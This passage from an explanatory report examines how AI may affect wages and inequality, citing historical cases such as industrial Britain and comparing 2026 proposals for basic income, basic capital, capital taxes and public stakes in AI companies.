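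*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, attributes the difference to who has to supply the judgment. A support agent can use a suggested reply as it stands, but a shop owner has to decide which of ten reasonable suggestions suits the shop. The guide also describes an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, which carries out work instead of suggesting it. Novices had verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for everyone else. The analysis was not an experiment, and Anthropic judged both expertise and success from the same sessions. But it suggests that the gap may widen as people move from asking AI for advice to supervising its work.

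A narrower gap in performance need not narrow the gap in pay. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments give everyone the same task, whereas a law firm has its junior staff draft memos and its partners look after clients. AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients, so a tool that lets a first-year associate draft as well as a partner may also give the firm less reason to hire the associate. In Makridis and Johnston's American wage data, college graduates gained the most, which fits Lichtinger's argument better than it fits the call-center study.

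### Why higher productivity may not raise wages

David Ricardo, the English economist who set out the theory of comparative advantage in 1817, came to fear that machines would leave workers without jobs. A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 observed that machines did take most of the jobs Ricardo knew, yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record high. This is the optimists' strongest argument from history. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson look at what happened to workers between Ricardo's time and ours.

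Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that it confuses what workers produce on average with what one more worker would add. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 shirts a day, and new machines then let 10 people make 1,200. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 120, but an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one. Wages rise if the technology also creates new tasks for people, or if it cuts costs so much that the industry expands and needs more staff. Self-checkout machines replace cashiers without creating new tasks, and they save the shop very little. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation".

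For workers to benefit, employers must also be forced to share the gain. The cotton gin made the American South far more productive in the early nineteenth century, but enslaved workers could neither leave nor bargain, and planters used the gin to expand slavery. Free workers have more choice, but an employer with few local rivals still doesn't have to pay them the full value of their work.

Early industrial Britain is Acemoglu and Johnson's main evidence. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many people worked longer hours in more dangerous places, and factories employed young children. Handloom weavers prospered at first, because spinning machines made yarn cheap and people still wove it by hand. Then power looms spread, and weavers' earnings fell by more than half. The weavers had few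 ways to resist. Parliament had banned unions in 1799, and in 1812 it made breaking certain machines punishable by death.

Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why wages grew faster than output per worker after 1840. First, railways and newer industries needed drivers, clerks, mechanics and engineers, so technology was creating work as well as replacing it. Second, workers developed what Acemoglu and Johnson call countervailing power, meaning enough organized strength to make owners share the gains. Workers formed unions, campaigned for the vote and won laws limiting factory hours.

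Allen's explanation of the same figures relies less on politics. He argues that early industry was short of capital, that high profits paid for more of it, and that wages rose once there were enough machines for each worker. The timing gives him some support, since wages began to improve in the 1840s, decades before British unions gained secure legal status in 1871. On either account, workers waited about sixty years for wages to improve, which was longer than most people's working lives at the time.

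Acemoglu and Johnson give a similar account of the United States. Wages kept up with productivity for about three decades after the Second World War, when union membership peaked at around a third of workers. Only about a tenth belong to unions now. Unions can influence how an employer uses a technology as well as what it pays. After a strike in 2023, for example, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which Hollywood studios can't require writers to use AI. This power depends on the employer needing the workers, so it would weaken as AI came closer to replacing them.

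### Building AI that helps workers

Erik Brynjolfsson sees the same danger in AI research. In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, he argues that researchers put too much effort into copying human abilities. Machines that copy workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power, whereas workers who use machines to do what people can't become more valuable and can demand part of the gain. He also thinks imitation is too low a goal. Automating all the work done in ancient Greece, for example, would have given people plenty of pottery and leisure but no antibiotics.

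Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives favor imitation anyway. Engineers like to measure machines against people, managers find it easier to replace a task than to redesign a business, and American law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor proposed ways to change these incentives in "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" (2023). They want governments to tax hiring and equipment more equally, pay for research on tools that complement workers, limit surveillance at work and give employees a say in how companies introduce AI. In "Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" (2026), they most emphasize tools that create new tasks for people. Tools that help beginners match experts are less clearly good for workers, because they can also reduce the value of the experts' skills.

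Critics doubt that anyone can reliably steer a technology as general as AI. The same model can help an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault or let the electrician's employer operate with half the staff, and its developer may not know which will happen. A technology's effect on workers can also reverse. An official in 1790 might have approved spinning machines as good for weavers, but the power loom soon began to take over the weavers' work.

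Acemoglu and Johnson answer with the example of renewable energy. Governments subsidized it without knowing which designs would succeed, and the cost of solar power fell enormously. But governments can measure the carbon a power station emits, and they have no similar way to measure whether software helps workers, particularly before companies have decided how to use it. Equalizing taxes on labor and equipment is more practical, because it doesn't require officials to judge individual products. It would make companies somewhat slower to replace people, but it can't guarantee that the AI they do buy will create new work.

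## The view that governments can share the gains, and why some doubt they will

Governments may be unable to steer AI toward helping workers, but they can still share the income it generates. People who hold this view want to extend the redistribution that rich countries already practice, but they disagree about what to tax and whether to give people money or ownership stakes. Skeptics mostly accept that redistribution could work, but doubt that governments would keep it up once they no longer needed most people's labor.

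### Cash, ownership and taxes

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone an ownership stake that pays returns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares both, along with the main taxes that could pay for them. In its model, production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither is much use without the other. When AI can do all the thinking, software is no longer scarce, because a company can copy it onto every chip it has. Chips and robots take longer to build, so they limit growth. Their owners eventually receive nearly all income, and the shares going to workers and AI software fall toward zero.

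A lasting policy therefore has to cover the income from hardware. A tax on the use of AI software (a "token tax", after the units of text that models process) could narrow income gaps as long as AI companies earn a lot, but its effect would fade as software's share of income fell.

Suppose one person receives 90 a year from capital and another receives 10. An equal payment to both makes their incomes relatively more equal but leaves the absolute gap at 80, so Growiec and colleagues treat a basic income as neutral until they know who pays for it. If the government taxes both incomes at 50% and divides the money equally, the two people end up with 70 and 30. If it instead gives them equal claims to half of the capital, the result is the same.

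Growiec and colleagues still see advantages in spreading the capital itself. A stake grows with the capital stock, whereas legislators have to keep raising a cash payment, and owners would lobby them to raise it slowly. Owners can also hide income from a yearly tax or move it abroad. But if people can sell their stakes, ownership will become concentrated again, as it did after Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s.

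| Policy | Effect on income gaps under full automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Large, and it also spreads ownership | The government has to get the shares from someone |
| Tax on capital, robots or compute, paid out as basic income | Large | Owners can move or hide capital |
| Auctioned permits to build robots and compute, paid out as basic income | Large | Governments have to monitor construction closely |
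| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | Smaller | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Smaller | Owners pay little on income they reinvest |
| Tax on AI use, paid out as basic income | None in the long run | Software's share of income shrinks |

This ranking depends on hardware staying scarcer than software. Nvidia's current profits fit that assumption, but the scarcity could change. The model gives no numerical estimates and leaves out how people's saving would respond to each tax. Trials of basic income have generally found that recipients work almost as much as before. But a trial can't show what happens when a whole country has to raise the money, and no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

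### What the taxes would cost

A tax can reduce the income available to share. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy whose households differ in skill and wealth. In its favorable scenario, automation makes the economy much more productive and many low-skilled tasks survive. A tax high enough to stop automation cuts total consumption by about 15%, from 1.474 to 1.246 in the model's units. In the adverse scenario, automation destroys more low-skilled work, makes old equipment obsolete and pushes people out of skilled jobs. Stopping automation in that scenario roughly doubles total consumption, from 0.609 to 1.246.

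Bayraktar chose these assumptions to show a range of outcomes and did not estimate them, so neither figure is a forecast. The adverse result depends heavily on whether automation helps people move into skilled jobs. If the same amount of automation did help them, consumption in that scenario would be 1.162 without any tax.

Poor, low-skilled households lose even in the favorable scenario, where automation lowers their average consumption from 0.844 to 0.702. Stopping automation would protect them, but the economy would forgo all the extra consumption automation brings, and there would be no gains to tax. These households make up about 16% of the population, so covering their loss would take only about a tenth of that extra consumption, leaving aside the cost of collecting it.

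Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as their labor still matters. Investors can respond to a tax by saving less, even if every country imposes it and they have nowhere to move their money. If they insist on 5% a year after tax and the government takes half of the return, they will fund only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less.

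Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. If savers insist on the same after-tax return and machines don't wear out, a 20% tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock by about 31% and output by about 14%. Wages fall to about 52, and the tax raises about 7. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would have about 59, slightly less than before the tax.

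This is a serious objection to a general tax on capital in the next decade or two, but it depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return. It also applies poorly to rents, because a chipmaker that earns far more than it needed to justify its investment would still have invested if the government had taxed part of the excess. Albrecht also treats workers as one group, although someone who has lost a job to AI would gain from a payment funded by slightly lower wages for everyone else.

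The objection is much weaker under full automation, because people would have almost no wages to lose. A capital tax would still slow growth and leave less to share later. Growiec and colleagues describe a compromise by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who would rely mainly on consumption taxes while labor still matters, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. They would turn to capital taxes if AI began to use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Trammell and Patel's global capital tax therefore suits the economy they predict better than the present one.

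### The proposals of 2026

In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A year earlier, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019 until it restructured in 2025.

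OpenAI returned to the subject of public ownership in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "early and exploratory". One is a state-run public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The document leaves open where the fund's first assets would come from, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In July, Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the government, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The tax he proposed in 2021 would have given the public a 5% stake in about two years and roughly 40% in twenty.

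In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends starting with measures to keep people in work: tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would add long-term income support. He suggests either a basic income, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, or capital accounts for everyone. He gives no rates or amounts.

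U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has the most detailed plan. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centers, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A business such as Google would first have to separate its AI operations from the rest. His office calls the share transfer a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But under the bill, a company that later sold new shares would have to give the government an equal number, which would make selling shares a more expensive way to pay for data centers.

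The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. The table applies the same rate to Altman's suggestion, using the $850 billion valuation of OpenAI from *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,000 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $100 |
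| 5% of OpenAI alone | $43 billion | $2 billion | about $6 |

The Fulcrum, which counts a slightly different group of companies, values the 5% stakes at about $800 billion and estimates that they would pay about $117 a year per person. None of these sums would replace a wage. The magazine Prospect reports that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so even Sanders's fund would pay out an amount equal to only about 3% of that. The fund could matter far more if AI companies grew to take a large share of the economy, which is also when people would need the money most.

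Collecting the money might be harder than the table suggests. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to pay its dividend, so the cash would have to come mainly from the companies. They would have to pay other shareholders the same amount per share, for a total of $700 billion a year, more than two and a half times Nvidia's current annual profit. Munis (2026) notes in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Sanders replies, correctly, that the public can't lose money on shares it never bought, but people who had come to depend on the payment could still lose it. Alaska's oil fund, for example, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023.

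Neither plan gives anything to people abroad. Sanders's $350 billion, divided among everyone in the world, would come to about $43 each. A few other countries have AI profits to share. In South Korea, whose memory-chip makers have gained enormously from AI, the presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom has suggested a "citizens' dividend" from the industry's excess profits. Most countries have no such industry, and their governments can't easily tax foreign owners of AI.

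President Trump also favors some form of public stake. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that in June Trump spoke of making the public "a partner with the companies" and said his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". He did not say how large the stake should be. Munis reports that Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

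Altman told Sanders that he could not support a 50% stake, and the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Talks about OpenAI's proposed 5% stake were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At the end of that month, open questions still included who would choose the investments and where the money would come from, according to Fortune (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

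### Why governments might not share

Many people don't expect to benefit from AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 24% of American adults thought AI would benefit them personally and 43% thought it would harm them, while 76% of AI experts expected to benefit. Some members of r/singularity, a large Reddit forum about advanced AI, look forward to abundance and a basic income, while others fear that the rich will abandon everyone they no longer need.

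Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a detailed case for that fear in their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse". They compare AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, because it loses revenue if they do badly or leave. A ruler with oil wells can pay the army and the civil service without that revenue. Equatorial Guinea, for example, has earned billions from oil while much of its population has stayed poor. If AI did most of the work, governments everywhere could fund themselves by taxing a few AI companies, and spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

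Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar argument from history in *Homo Deus*. Twentieth-century states built mass schooling and health care partly because they needed millions of capable workers and soldiers. He warns that AI could create a "useless class" of people whom neither the economy nor the army needs, and that elites might then stop paying for their welfare. Such people also couldn't strike, so they would lose the leverage that unions once gave workers.

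"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen without anyone intending it. People now influence the economy through their work and what they buy. If wages fell to a small part of income, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Competition would also push companies to leave more decisions to AI, because those that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive. A basic income would restore some of people's spending power but leave them reliant on a government that no longer needed them.

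Governments already support many people whose work they don't need. The United States spends about $1.5 trillion a year on Social Security, mostly for retired people, and politicians rarely dare to cut it because retired people vote. Norway's government shares the proceeds from the country's oil. Its oil fund is now worth roughly $2 trillion, according to the Hoover Institution, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Sanders's fund would be worth about $20,000 per American.

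These examples refute the idea that governments share only with people who work, but they don't show what would happen under full automation. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes. Retired people can rely on younger relatives who work and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet had to remain a democracy when almost nobody's labor mattered. Norway's experience does suggest that it helps to decide who owns the income before it becomes very large.

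Public ownership could also give governments too much power. 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has warned that nationalizing AI would merge the state with the companies and could lead to a social credit system, in which the government monitors and scores its citizens. A minority stake would give the government much less control than nationalization, but Sanders's bill would still give it half of the votes and as many board seats as its shares could secure.

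Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the companies would gain influence over the government. If the fund's value rose with Nvidia's, officials would have a reason to support chip sales and relax regulation. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would let board members put safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, but each such decision could reduce voters' dividends. Norway limits this conflict of interest by investing its fund abroad, in small stakes in thousands of companies. A diversified American fund, like the one OpenAI describes, would give officials less reason to favor AI companies, but it would also collect less if those companies took most of the gains.
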